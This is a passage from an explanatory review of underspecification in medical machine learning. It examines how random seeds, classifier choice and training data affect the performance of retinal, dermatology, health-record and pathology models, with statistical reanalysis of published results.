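| Support vector machine, 672 pixels | 0.662 (0.581–0.739) | 0.716 (0.671–0.760) |
| Logistic regression, 672 pixels | 0.637 (0.580–0.699) | 0.503 (0.469–0.550) |

A developer who followed the usual practice of keeping the model that performed best on Canon photographs would have picked the boosted trees, and kappa would have fallen by 0.165 on Nikon photographs. These rows are only three of twenty combinations, but at all four image sizes the support vector machine scored higher on Nikon photographs than on Canon ones, while the boosted trees scored lower.

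In the study's grading results, the choice of classifier determined whether the change of camera did any harm, although the study concludes that the classifier matters less than the camera. This is underspecification arising from the choice of classifier rather than the seed. The cause of the shift is less clear, because graders judged 18.6% of the Nikon photographs inadequate in quality, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones. Image quality may have contributed as much as the camera's optics to the difference between the classifiers.

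Refitting only the last layer gives a much narrower spread, as expected when the pretrained network stays fixed. In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared many models on ten public retinal collections, nine from desktop cameras and one from a mobile device. For each of 16 pretrained networks, they refitted a final linear layer ten times on resampled training photographs. Each network's average change in AUC was between −0.012 and +0.004.

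Differences between pretrained models were far larger. Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma 4B are language models that accept images, and MedGemma is adapted for medicine. Both had an average AUC of 0.88 on a Brazilian collection of desktop photographs. On the mobile collection, also from Brazil, Gemma scored 0.61 and MedGemma 0.71. The two models differ in size and training data, so their gap on the mobile photographs is not evidence about seeds. The mobile collection also has different patients and a different mix of diagnoses, so the device may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

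The seed can matter more when the whole network is fine-tuned. Sourav and colleagues fine-tuned all of RETFound, but with only one seed. The model was 89.3% accurate on held-out photographs, but on the 800 outside photographs it labelled only 8.1% of the healthy eyes as healthy. Their other systems failed in the same direction, which suggests a shared cause, but a single run can't show how much RETFound's results would change with another seed.

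## Skin models and skin tone

Skin diseases can look different on light and dark skin, and many public collections contain few photographs of dark skin. A model trained on such a collection may be less accurate for people with dark skin. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 114 skin conditions and found that it was most accurate on skin types similar to those in its training images.

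The dermatology experiment in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested whether the seed alone changes how accurate a model is for patients of a particular skin type. An imbalance in the training data, by contrast, would tend to affect every model a pipeline produces.

### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

Researchers usually group patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, skin that almost never does. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that the scale is a poor measure of skin tone because it describes how easily ultraviolet light damages the skin. A person's type stays the same for life, while their tone changes with exposure to the sun. The first version had no categories for dark skin, and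 critics object that the current one still divides light skin more finely than dark. Alternatives that measure tone include the Monk scale and the individual typology angle, which is calculated from the colour of the skin.

D'Amour and Heller explain that laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated the Fitzpatrick types in the dermatology experiment from existing photographs and may have made mistakes. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) suggests how rough such labels can be. Fitzpatrick labels from crowd workers had a weighted kappa of 0.66, and a neural network's had 0.53. The network's estimates of the typology angle were much better. Their agreement with a colorimeter, a device that measures colour directly, was 0.94. By the network's estimates, fewer than 1% of the people in two public skin collections had type V or VI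 skin.

Labelling errors put some patients in the wrong skin-type group, often a neighbouring one. If these errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes, they make the groups more alike, so a real effect of the seed within one skin type would look smaller than it is.

### Accuracy by skin type in ten models

D'Amour and colleagues used a pipeline that identifies skin conditions from clinical photographs. As in the retinal experiment, they fine-tuned one pretrained network ten times, changing only the random starting weights. They scored each model by its top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which its top-ranked diagnosis was correct. They calculated this for the whole test set of about 4,080 cases and separately for each skin type.

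The ten models' accuracies varied more within individual skin types than overall, particularly for types II and IV. On these test cases, some models would have seemed to perform less evenly across skin types than others from the same pipeline.

Accuracy always varies more in a small group, so D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether group size could explain the spread. For type IV, it works like this:

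1. Record whether each model was right or wrong on each test case.
2. Calculate the ten models' accuracies on the 798 type IV cases, and the variance of those ten numbers.
3. Shuffle the skin-type labels among all the test cases. There are still 798 cases labelled type IV, but they are now a random selection.
4. Calculate the variance of the ten accuracies on this random selection.
5. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a variance at least as large as the real one.

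The shuffle moves only the labels, so a case that all ten models got wrong stays that way. The comparison therefore preserves the models' tendency to fail on the same patients.

The table gives the p-values, along with a calculation of how much equally good models would differ by chance, in percentage points.

| Skin type | Test cases | p-value | Standard error of the difference between two models | Typical gap between the best and worst of ten models |
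|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 | 3.7 | 8.1 |

The last two columns assume that, for any two models, exactly one is right on 15% of cases. Each case scores +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The difference in accuracy is the average of these scores. If the two models are equally accurate overall, the variance of a single score is 0.15, so the standard error of the difference over *n* cases is √(0.15/*n*).

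That the models differ on 15% of cases is a plausible assumption. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier finding that two versions of a network trained with different seeds disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. In its comparison of a small and a large network on five kinds of medical image, average error rates ranged from about 1% to 17%. Telling many skin conditions apart may well be harder than those tasks. If the models differed on 25% of cases, the figures in the last two columns would be about 1.3 times as large.

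Chance alone could therefore produce an eight-point gap between the best and worst of ten equally good models on type V skin. D'Amour and colleagues expected this group to be too small for a reliable result. They also expected results for type III, which makes up most of the test set, to resemble those for the whole set. The spread for type II looks wide but is consistent with noise. They gave no p-values for types I and VI, which made up at most about 3% of the cases, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the darkest skin.

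### How strong the type IV result is

Only type IV stands out, with a p-value of 0.03, but it is one of four tests, and running more tests raises the chance that at least one gives a low p-value by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, which raises 0.03 to 0.12, or to 0.06 if we count only types II and IV, the two that D'Amour and colleagues singled out. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05. A real effect is still possible, because the correction is conservative and ten models are a small sample.

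The permutation test also can't show whether the models learned different rules for type IV skin or the type IV cases are simply harder. Models make more errors on hard cases and so disagree more often, which widens the spread in accuracy even if their errors are scattered at random. For ten models, a p-value of 0.03 corresponds to a variance roughly twice what chance would produce. If pairs of models differed on 20% of type IV cases instead of 15%, the variance expected from scattered errors would be a third higher, and the p-value would rise to about 0.13 before any correction for multiple tests.

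Testing the ten models on new type IV cases would help settle the matter, because their accuracy rankings would stay similar only if the differences between them were systematic. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) illustrates the need for such a check, although it used clinical models of different types rather than retrained copies. It ranked patient subgroups by their vulnerability to disagreement between models. The rank correlation between the validation and test data was 0.032, so the subgroups that looked most vulnerable in one sample were not generally the most vulnerable in the other.

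D'Amour and colleagues call their skin results exploratory and say that the variation for type IV "seems to be more systematic". D'Amour and Heller are less guarded in their 2021 summary. They write that the seed caused variation between skin-type subgroups similar to the variation on the new retinal camera, and they mention possible labelling errors but not the p-values or sampling noise. The general claim in the paper's abstract became more cautious between versions. The preprint has "We show that this problem appears" in many practical pipelines, while the final 2022 version has "We provide evidence".

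### Changing the photograph instead of the seed

A model can give conflicting results for the same patient without being retrained. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles and did about as well as dermatologists on standard image sets. The researchers kept each trained model fixed and varied only the photograph.

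One test set came from a teledermatology service, where staff often photograph a lesion several times in one session. For 24 (30%) of the 79 lesions with repeat photographs, the main model classified at least one photograph as melanoma and at least one as harmless. Young and colleagues also rotated and flipped images and changed their brightness and contrast. These simple alterations led to false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

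Most changes in predicted risk were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points, but a change of that size can flip the result for a lesion close to the decision threshold, which was 20.9% in the teledermatology set. The number of decision flips also depends on how many alterations the researchers try, because a lesion counts as flipped if any one of them changes its result. The models were unstable even though they had seen the same kinds of alteration during training.

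Like the ink study, this stress test reveals fragility but can't show whether the seed matters. Young and colleagues found similar instability in their other models, which suggests the weakness is common, but they didn't set out to compare seeds.

### How chance produces gaps between groups

Fairness studies often report the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring groups. Since this gap can't be negative, chance produces one even when a model works equally well for every group. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) estimated this chance gap for their own models by repeatedly resampling the test patients. For published studies, they estimated it from the group sizes.

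Earlier researchers had reported AUC gaps between lighter and darker skin of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.15 for three skin classifiers. When these gaps were retested, none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.05 in groups of the size tested. A real gap could still exist, because in simulations the test typically detected a true AUC difference of 0.10 only 71% of the time, even without the correction. Published gaps in error rates were significant much more often than gaps in AUC. Of the 49 error-rate gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues examined across several kinds of medical image, 36 were significant.

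The measured accuracy gap also depends on the number of skin-tone groups. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), dividing patients into six groups instead of three increased the gap for each of three network designs, from 8.1 to 11.2 points (a factor of 1.4), from 5.1 to 11.5 (2.3) and from 6.7 to 10.3 (1.5). These increases alone are no evidence that the finer groups revealed a real disparity, although a finer division can uncover a badly served group that a broad one hides. If the gaps were entirely noise, going from three equal groups to six should roughly double them, because the extremes would come from more groups, each with half as many patients.

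### Retraining and the size of the gap

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured the effect of the seed, using chest X-rays. They took a network pretrained on general images and trained it further on X-rays with three training objectives and three seeds for each. They then fitted simple classifiers to the output to detect 13 findings, such as a collapsed lung. For each classifier, they calculated how much the false positive rate (the share of X-rays without the finding that the classifier wrongly flags) differed between racial groups.

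The largest and smallest gaps among the three seeds differed by a median of 0.013, or 1.3 false alarms per 100 X-rays. Changing the training objective altered the gap by a median of 0.041. On the same patients, classifiers built on publicly available networks had a median gap of 0.210, so a change of 0.013 would rarely affect whether a gap exists or which group has more false alarms. This near-null result for the seed comes from only three seeds per objective, but they varied a stage of pretraining that D'Amour and colleagues had held fixed.

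The result of any future test of seeds could depend on which gap between groups it measures. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 classifiers built on public networks had a significant racial gap in AUC, but 107 had a significant gap in false positives at one hospital and 54 did at the other. These classifiers ranked patients about equally well in every group but gave some groups higher scores overall, so more healthy patients in those groups crossed the shared threshold. If the seed affected those scores as it affected calibration on the fifth retinal camera, a comparison of AUCs could miss the effect.

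For skin images, Shah and colleagues trained each model 20 times, changing the seed and the data split together. They used 165 training images per model and tested on 50 images from each of three skin-type groups. The table gives the mean AUC and its standard deviation across the 20 runs.

| Training images | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each group | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.03 |
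| Types I–II only | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |
| Types III–IV only | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |
| Types V–VI only | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |

With balanced training data, the models did best on the darkest skin. If the scores for different groups varied independently from run to run, the gap of 0.10 between types V–VI and types I–II would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. It would usually fall between almost nothing and about 0.20, and would reverse in only about one run in 40. The gap of 0.03 between types III–IV and types I–II would reverse in roughly a quarter of runs, so a researcher who trained a single model could easily report the wrong direction.

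These runs can't isolate the effect of the seed because the training images also changed. Models trained on 165 images probably also vary more than models trained on thousands. Averaging over 20 runs doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of test images. With 25 benign and 25 malignant images per group, the standard error of the AUC gap for a single model is about 0.07, so the advantage for dark skin could partly reflect easier test images.

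The choice of training images had a larger effect than the typical variation between runs. The lead of types V–VI over types I–II was 0.01 for models trained only on types I–II and 0.14 for those trained only on types V–VI. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) controlled the proportions of men and women and of different ages in a large set of skin images, and also found that training data influence such gaps. Differences between the sexes arose mainly from an imbalance in the training data. Younger patients got the most accurate results across the many training sets, whatever the age balance, so the age gap is unlikely to be due to the seed, and adding older patients would probably not close it.

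A speech-recognition study provides clearer evidence that the seed can change gaps between groups, though it used no medical data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with six different seeds. The share of words the model got wrong on a held-out test varied by only 0.04 percentage points across seeds. On a separate collection of recordings from speakers of several ethnic groups, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points. The 95% confidence interval for a single model was 1.76 points wide, so the choice of test recordings probably doesn't explain the variation between seeds.

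They also enlarged a test of different accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings fell ninefold, while the spread between seeds hardly changed, as expected if the models really differed. But much of that difference was in overall accuracy on the new recordings rather than in how the models treated different accents. When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the seed mattered less for most of the gaps they measured. No one has comparably enlarged the skin-type experiment, and its type V result still rests on 109 cases.

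## Health-record models, hospital routine and patient subgroups

A blood test appears in an electronic health record only if someone ordered it, so the record reflects the habits of the staff as well as the condition of the patient. A model can use either to predict disease. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, differ in how much they rely on staff habits.

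Acute kidney injury affects about 10–20% of adults in hospital and more than half of intensive care patients, according to *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, a validation study at several hospitals. Early treatment may improve outcomes, so developers have built many models to warn doctors in advance. Several have an AUC above 0.90 on data from the setting where they were developed, but researchers have rarely tested them at other hospitals or under realistic conditions.

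D'Amour and colleagues worked with a model for predicting kidney injury that Nenad Tomašev and others had developed from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It divides a hospital stay into six-hour blocks and updates the patient's risk after each one. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* gives its AUC as 0.934 for injuries within 24 hours, 0.921 within 48 hours and 0.914 within 72 hours. The model predicted 55.8% of all kidney injuries in hospital and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis. The retraining experiment used the 48-hour predictions.

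### What the hour of a blood test reveals

Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, and doctors diagnose acute kidney injury mainly from a rise in its level. Most hospital patients have their creatinine measured in the morning as part of a routine set of tests. When staff are worried about a patient, they may take extra samples at other hours and order only the few tests they need quickly.

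The veterans' records show the effect of this routine. Among all patients, the prevalence of kidney injury was about 2.2% whatever the time of day. Among patients who had a creatinine sample taken, it was 5.4% in the morning and 9.2% at night. (These are shares of six-hour blocks rather than of patients, so they are lower than the share of patients who have an injury at some point in their stay.)

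A model given only the fact that blood was drawn at night, without the test result, could therefore raise its risk estimate from 2.2% to 9.2% and be right on average. This cue depends on the hospital's routine. If another hospital measured every patient's creatinine at night, the prevalence among patients sampled at night would equal the overall prevalence. If that were also 2.2%, the model's estimate of 9.2% would be about four times too high.

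A model that relied on the creatinine level and its recent trend would be less affected by such a change. The two models could perform equally well on held-out records from the original hospitals, because the patients who get extra tests are often the ones whose results are getting worse. The hour of the test then has the same role as contrast in the two-input retinal example.

Hospital routine is hard to separate completely from illness, because kidney function varies over the day and the other tests ordered alongside creatinine contain information about the patient. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the timing and choice of tests as only an approximate measure of hospital routine.

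### Fifteen models on altered records

The model is a recurrent network, which processes a record one block at a time and carries forward a numerical summary of the earlier blocks. D'Amour and colleagues trained three types of recurrent network, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), with five seeds each. The types differ in how they update the summary.

The researchers tested the 15 models on the original test records and on two altered versions. In the first, they shifted every entry in a patient's record by the same number of hours. This preserved the order of events and the intervals between them, but an early-morning test might now appear in the afternoon. In the second, they also deleted every blood test outside a basic panel, which includes creatinine, glucose and a few salts. In these contrastive tests, a model that relied only on the patient's physiology should give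 nearly the same predictions as it did on the original records.

They measured performance with the normalised area under the precision–recall curve (normalised PRAUC). Precision is the share of a model's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases that it flags. Suppose 22 of 1,000 blocks precede a kidney injury, and a model flags 30 blocks, 10 of them correctly. Its precision is 10/30, or 33%, and its recall is 10/22, or 45%. The 20 false alerts are only about 2% of the 978 negative blocks, but they are two-thirds of all the alerts staff receive. When the outcome is rare, precision shows the burden of false alerts more clearly than the AUC does.

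Lowering the decision threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (the PRAUC) is the average precision across all levels of recall. Even the worst possible ranking has an area above zero, and this minimum depends on the prevalence π:

PRAUC_min = 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × ln(1 − π)

The normalised score rescales the area so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

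normalised PRAUC = (PRAUC − PRAUC_min) / (1 − PRAUC_min)

At a prevalence of 2.2%, the minimum is about 0.011, so the correction is small. On a scale of 0 to 100, random guessing would score about 1, while the kidney models scored around 35. Each extra point means roughly one more correct alert per 100, averaged over all levels of recall.

The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores on that scale.

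| Models | Test records | Range in points |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | Unaltered, within each time of day | 1.1–1.2 |
| All 15 | Time of day shifted | 1.47 |
| All 15 | Time of day shifted and tests cut to the basic panel | 1.74 |
| Five LSTMs | Time of day shifted and tests cut to the basic panel | 0.45 |

The spread across all 15 models grew by about half but remained small, and much of it was between network types. If type made no difference, five models from a group of 15 with a range of 1.74 points would typically span about 1.2 points. The five LSTMs, which differed only in their seeds, spanned 0.45. The wider spread may still reflect underspecification, since the choice of network type can also be arbitrary, but it is weak evidence of how much the seed alone matters.

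The preprint reports the held-out scores inconsistently, so even the wider spread after the alterations is uncertain. The main text puts the 15 held-out scores between 34.59 and 36.61, a range of 2.02 points. If that is right, the models differed less after the alterations than before, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. But that range fits poorly with the individual scores in the appendix, which the table above uses. In the appendix, the range within each time of day is little more than half as wide, and even the lowest score after the time shift, 34.74, is higher than the main text's minimum for unaltered records. The individual scores seem more reliable, but the comparison of ranges is too uncertain to support much on its own.

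### Alerts that disappear when the clock changes

Changes in individual decisions are stronger evidence than changes in an average score, which can stay the same while a model flags different patients. D'Amour and colleagues compared two LSTMs that differed only in their seeds, using the blocks in which staff had measured creatinine. They moved early-morning records to the afternoon and counted how many alerts each model lost.

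| | First LSTM | Second LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts lost | 1,400 | 1,206 |
| As a share of 332,743 early-morning creatinine samples | 0.42% | 0.36% |
| Lost by both models | 423 | 423 |
| Share of the model's lost alerts that the other also lost | 30% | 35% |

The clock change removed at least one model's alert in 2,183 cases, and in 1,760 of these it removed only one model's. So if a hospital rescheduled its blood tests, which patients were affected would depend largely on which model it had installed.

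The decision flips are a tiny share of all samples, but most samples would never have caused an alert, so it is more useful to compare the flips with the number of original alerts. If each model had flagged 5% of the early-morning samples, for example, it would have raised about 16,600 alerts. Changing the hour would have removed about 8% of them in the first model and 7% in the second.

A lost alert doesn't always mean a missed injury. Some lost alerts would have been false alarms, and losing those is an improvement. A model may also flag the same patient six hours later, though that delay can still matter in a condition where a prediction's value depends on its timing.

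The two models could have responded equally strongly to the time shift and still lost different alerts, so the small overlap doesn't prove that they relied on the clock to different degrees. Most flips probably involved patients whose risk was only just above the threshold, and models with different seeds place different patients there even on unaltered records. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) studies this kind of disagreement by retraining each model 100 times. Researchers could reduce its effect on the overlap by counting flips only among patients whom both models had originally flagged and had given similar risks.

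The totals are more informative about reliance on the clock. The first model lost 16% more alerts than the second. A difference that large, about 4.6 standard errors, would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the samples were independent, but the same patient can contribute many samples, so the true uncertainty is larger. D'Amour and colleagues also found that the risk estimates changed much more in one model than in the other. This suggests that the seed affected how much the models in this pair used hospital routine, but the five LSTMs form ten possible pairs, and one pair can't show what is typical.

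In their 2021 summary, D'Amour and Heller state the conclusion more broadly, writing that underspecification affects how much kidney models rely on operational rather than physiological signals. The decision flips support that claim better than the average scores do. All the models may also have depended on hospital routine.

### Training without timestamps

Removing the time of day from the data is an obvious remedy. D'Amour and colleagues trained a model without timestamps, and its normalised PRAUC was 0.368, compared with a reported range of 0.346 to 0.366 for the models trained with them. The small lead comes from one training run and could be luck, but there is no sign that the model needed timestamps to predict kidney injury.

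Deleting timestamps from the data leaves other clues to the time of day, which could still be recovered with 85% accuracy. Much of this information comes from the pattern of tests, since a long routine panel suggests the morning and a short urgent one suggests another time.

The model may not use the information even though it is still available. A further stress test could settle the question by altering the remaining traces, for example by cutting the morning panel down to the tests that staff order at night, and comparing the predicted risks. Shifting the clock again would not help, because it leaves the order and spacing of events unchanged. A model without timestamps would receive the same input as before and pass automatically.

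Removing those traces as well would discard clinical information. A potassium result can indicate both that someone ordered a full panel and that the patient's kidneys are failing, so deleting it would hide some of the physiology along with part of the routine. A developer could instead teach the model not to depend on a particular schedule by training it on records in which the timing and selection of tests vary at random. This would address only the hospital routines that the developer thought to vary.

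### Seeds and patient groups

The kidney experiment tested hospital routine by comparing times of day and sets of blood tests across all patients together. It therefore provides no evidence on whether the seed changes how well a model works for older people, women or members of an ethnic minority. The data would also have been poorly suited to comparing the sexes, because most US veterans are men.

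In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to predict whether patients would die in hospital, changing only the random seed between models. The records came from two American intensive-care collections, MIMIC-III and eICU. The study examined how disagreement between the models varied with patients' ethnicity, gender, age and length of stay.

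Models retrained with different seeds can disagree about individual patients in a group yet serve the group as a whole about equally well. Suppose each patient's estimated risk moves by about five percentage points from one seed to the next, in random directions. Across 1,000 patients, the average estimate would move by only about 0.16 points. If a new seed instead lowered the estimated risk of every patient over 80 by two points, each change would be small, but the group would get fewer alerts. To detect a group-wide shift like this, researchers have to score every retrained model separately on each group and compare the scores.

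Differences in underlying risk also complicate the comparison. If a patient's risk is close to zero, the models' estimates have little room to differ, whereas estimates near 30% can vary in both directions. Older patients die more often, so estimates for them could differ more even if age itself made no difference. A fair comparison would match patients from different groups on their average predicted risk.

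*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* reports that recall for patients over 50 had a standard deviation above 0.20 across seeds, but this group was far too small to show an effect of the seed. The main test set included only 13 patients over 50, nine of whom had diabetes, so detecting one more or one fewer of the nine changes recall by 11.1 percentage points. The study attributes the variation to the small number of patients and to which patients fell into each test set. Choosing nine patients at random would by itself give recall a standard deviation of up to about 0.17.

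The difficulty remains in much larger datasets if researchers divide them into small subgroups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* used 65,078 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same collection, and 188,230 from eICU, which covers 208 hospitals. It compared two types of model for predicting death, a random forest and logistic regression, across 158 subgroups. In nine subgroups, the difference in AUC between the models was distinguishable from a preset minimum. Only one of these, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for a reliable result.

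That difference isn't evidence of underspecification. The study counted models as equally good only if their overall AUC was within 0.02 of the best, and logistic regression fell 0.049 short. A hospital would have a reason to prefer the better model before looking at any subgroup.

The study's ranking of subgroups also combines disagreement with the death rate. Its vulnerability index is

*V* = 0.25*D* + 0.25*S* + 0.5*DS*

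where *D* is the difference in AUC between the models divided by 0.30, and *S* = 1 − e^(−3π) increases with the group's death rate π. With a death rate of 30%, a group would have an index of 0.15 even if the two models had exactly the same AUC. The cardiac group's index was 0.193. The index may help a hospital decide which patients to check first, but it can't serve as a measure of how much the choice of model matters.

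These collections are large enough to test directly how the random seed affects performance in patient subgroups. If two retrained models differ in correctness on 15% of patients, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points in a group of 10,000, far smaller than the standard error for type V skin in the dermatology experiment. Estimates of recall would be less precise because recall depends only on the patients who have the outcome. In a group with 1,000 deaths, the standard error of the difference in recall would be about 1.2 points if the models also differed on 15% of the patients who died.

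The score would need to be chosen carefully, because a model tends to get a higher precision–recall score in a group where the outcome is more common, even if it ranks patients no better there. The normalised version corrects for the lowest possible score but doesn't fully remove this advantage. Kidney-injury diagnoses may also be less complete in one group. If doctors measure creatinine less often there, they will miss more injuries, and the evaluation will count some correct alerts as false alarms.

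### Other hospitals and pretrained models

Evidence on whether the seed matters more at a new hospital is also limited, and one recent study found less variation across seeds at an outside hospital. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) describes a network pretrained on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and fine-tuned with three seeds to predict abnormal laboratory test results. The average AUC across tests was 0.615 on held-out patients from the training source, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.004, and 0.625 on records from an outside hospital in MIMIC-IV, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

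The measured spread was therefore no wider at the outside hospital. But three runs give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the true spread there could have been about three times as large as the internal one. The outside score is also an average over 47 prediction tasks, so if the seed made the model better at predicting high creatinine and worse at predicting low potassium, the two effects would partly cancel.

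*GlucoPRISM* (2026), a study of models pretrained on glucose measurements, varied the pretraining seed, kept everything else fixed, and tested the models on 14 combinations of a task and a patient cohort. Across three seeds, the average score of about 68 had a standard deviation of 0.15, while the typical standard deviation within a single combination was 1.56, about ten times as large. A hospital that wanted the model for one task would need the second figure, because the first understates how much the score on that task could vary with the seed.

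Training three more models with new seeds raised the standard deviation of the average from 0.15 to 0.53. If the 14 combinations varied independently, averaging them would reduce a spread of 1.56 to about 0.42, so the first three seeds had probably produced unusually similar averages. The same could have happened in the electrocardiogram study.

Developers now also pretrain foundation models on whole health records, often by training a network to predict the next entry in a patient's history. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that such a model can absorb a hospital's recording habits. A missing test may mean that a doctor thought it unnecessary, and a diagnosis may appear because the hospital needed it for billing. A network has to learn these habits to predict the next entry, since they help determine what gets recorded. The paper presents this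 as a risk and doesn't measure it. Changing only the fine-tuning seed might not reveal such habits, because every model would inherit them from pretraining.

How developers sample records for pretraining can also affect which patients influence the model most. In *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling*, Placidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual method joins all patients' histories into one long sequence and trains on sections of it. A patient with 10,000 entries then has about 20 times as much influence as one with 500. Patients with long records tend to be sicker or use the hospital more. The researchers instead sampled by patient and controlled how much weight each one received, which improved average performance on clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV. The average doesn't show which patients benefited, and those with short records may gain more than those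 with long ones.

Some developers report results by patient group. *EHR2Path* (2025), which models the course of a patient's care from several kinds of record, found broadly similar performance for men and women and somewhat larger differences by age. For predicting emergency admission, accuracy was 0.67 for one sex and 0.69 for the other, and specificity was 0.70 and 0.76. To find out whether the six-point difference in specificity is typical of the pipeline or particular to one trained model, the developers would need to measure it in models trained with other seeds.

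## Tissue-slide models in unseen hospitals

To find out whether breast cancer has spread, a pathologist examines thin slices of lymph node under a microscope. The laboratory stains the tissue to make the cells visible, and many hospitals now scan the slides into a computer. Stains and scanners vary between hospitals, so similar tissue can differ in colour.

Camelyon17-WILDS is a public dataset for retraining a model and testing it on slides from hospitals not seen in training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled it as one of the ten datasets in *WILDS* for studying distribution shift. It has 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into about 450,000 small square patches. The model has to decide whether a patch has tumour in its centre. Half the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

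Three hospitals supply the training patches. A fourth, the validation hospital, is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth as the test hospital because its patches looked the most different from the rest.

### The baseline over ten seeds

Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network from scratch with ten seeds. They also tried three methods meant to help a model work across hospitals. CORAL and IRM penalise features that behave differently between training hospitals, and Group DRO gives more weight to the training hospital with the highest error. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over ten seeds, in per cent.

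| Training method | Test hospital | Validation hospital | Training hospitals, held-out patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 84.9 ± 3.1 | 93.2 ± 5.2 |
| CORAL | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 95.4 ± 3.6 |
| IRM | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 91.6 ± 7.7 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 85.5 ± 2.2 | 93.7 ± 5.2 |

With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the scores of the best and worst of ten models would typically be about 20 points apart in the test hospital. Some models did well everywhere, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them from their scores in the other four hospitals. Scores in the validation hospital were also a poor guide for choosing a training method. CORAL scored 1.3 points higher than ordinary training there and varied less, but it scored 10.8 points lower in the test hospital. The small spread in the validation hospital is partly artificial, because Koh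 and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored highest there during training.

They therefore asked anyone submitting results on this dataset to train with ten seeds, compared with three for most other WILDS datasets. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 5.2 points with three seeds and 2.9 with ten. With three seeds, a method could easily appear several points better by luck.

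To check whether the test hospital's slides were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the original drop came from the change of hospital. But the standard deviation across models was also higher with the extra slide, at 9.8 points compared with 6.3 without it.

The baseline is weaker evidence of underspecification than it first appears. Koh and colleagues describe the models as consistently accurate in the training hospitals, but the standard deviation was 5.2 points there and 6.4 in the test hospital. With ten runs, the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. A single bad run could explain the spread in the training hospitals, since nine models at 94.8% and one at 78.4% would give the reported mean and standard deviation. A better test of underspecification would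 compare models with equal scores in the training hospitals.

### Equal accuracy at home, unequal accuracy elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Accuracy on the Line*, using hundreds of models of different designs. On many other datasets, they found that a model's ordinary accuracy almost determines its accuracy after a shift. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy explains, was 0.98 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. It was above 0.99 for 1,060 models tested on a rebuilt version of a standard set of everyday photographs. Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but models with the same ordinary accuracy still had nearly the same accuracy as each other.

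Camelyon17-WILDS was one of the exceptions, with an R² of 0.40. Models that were 95% accurate in the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (no better than guessing) to about 95% in the test hospital.
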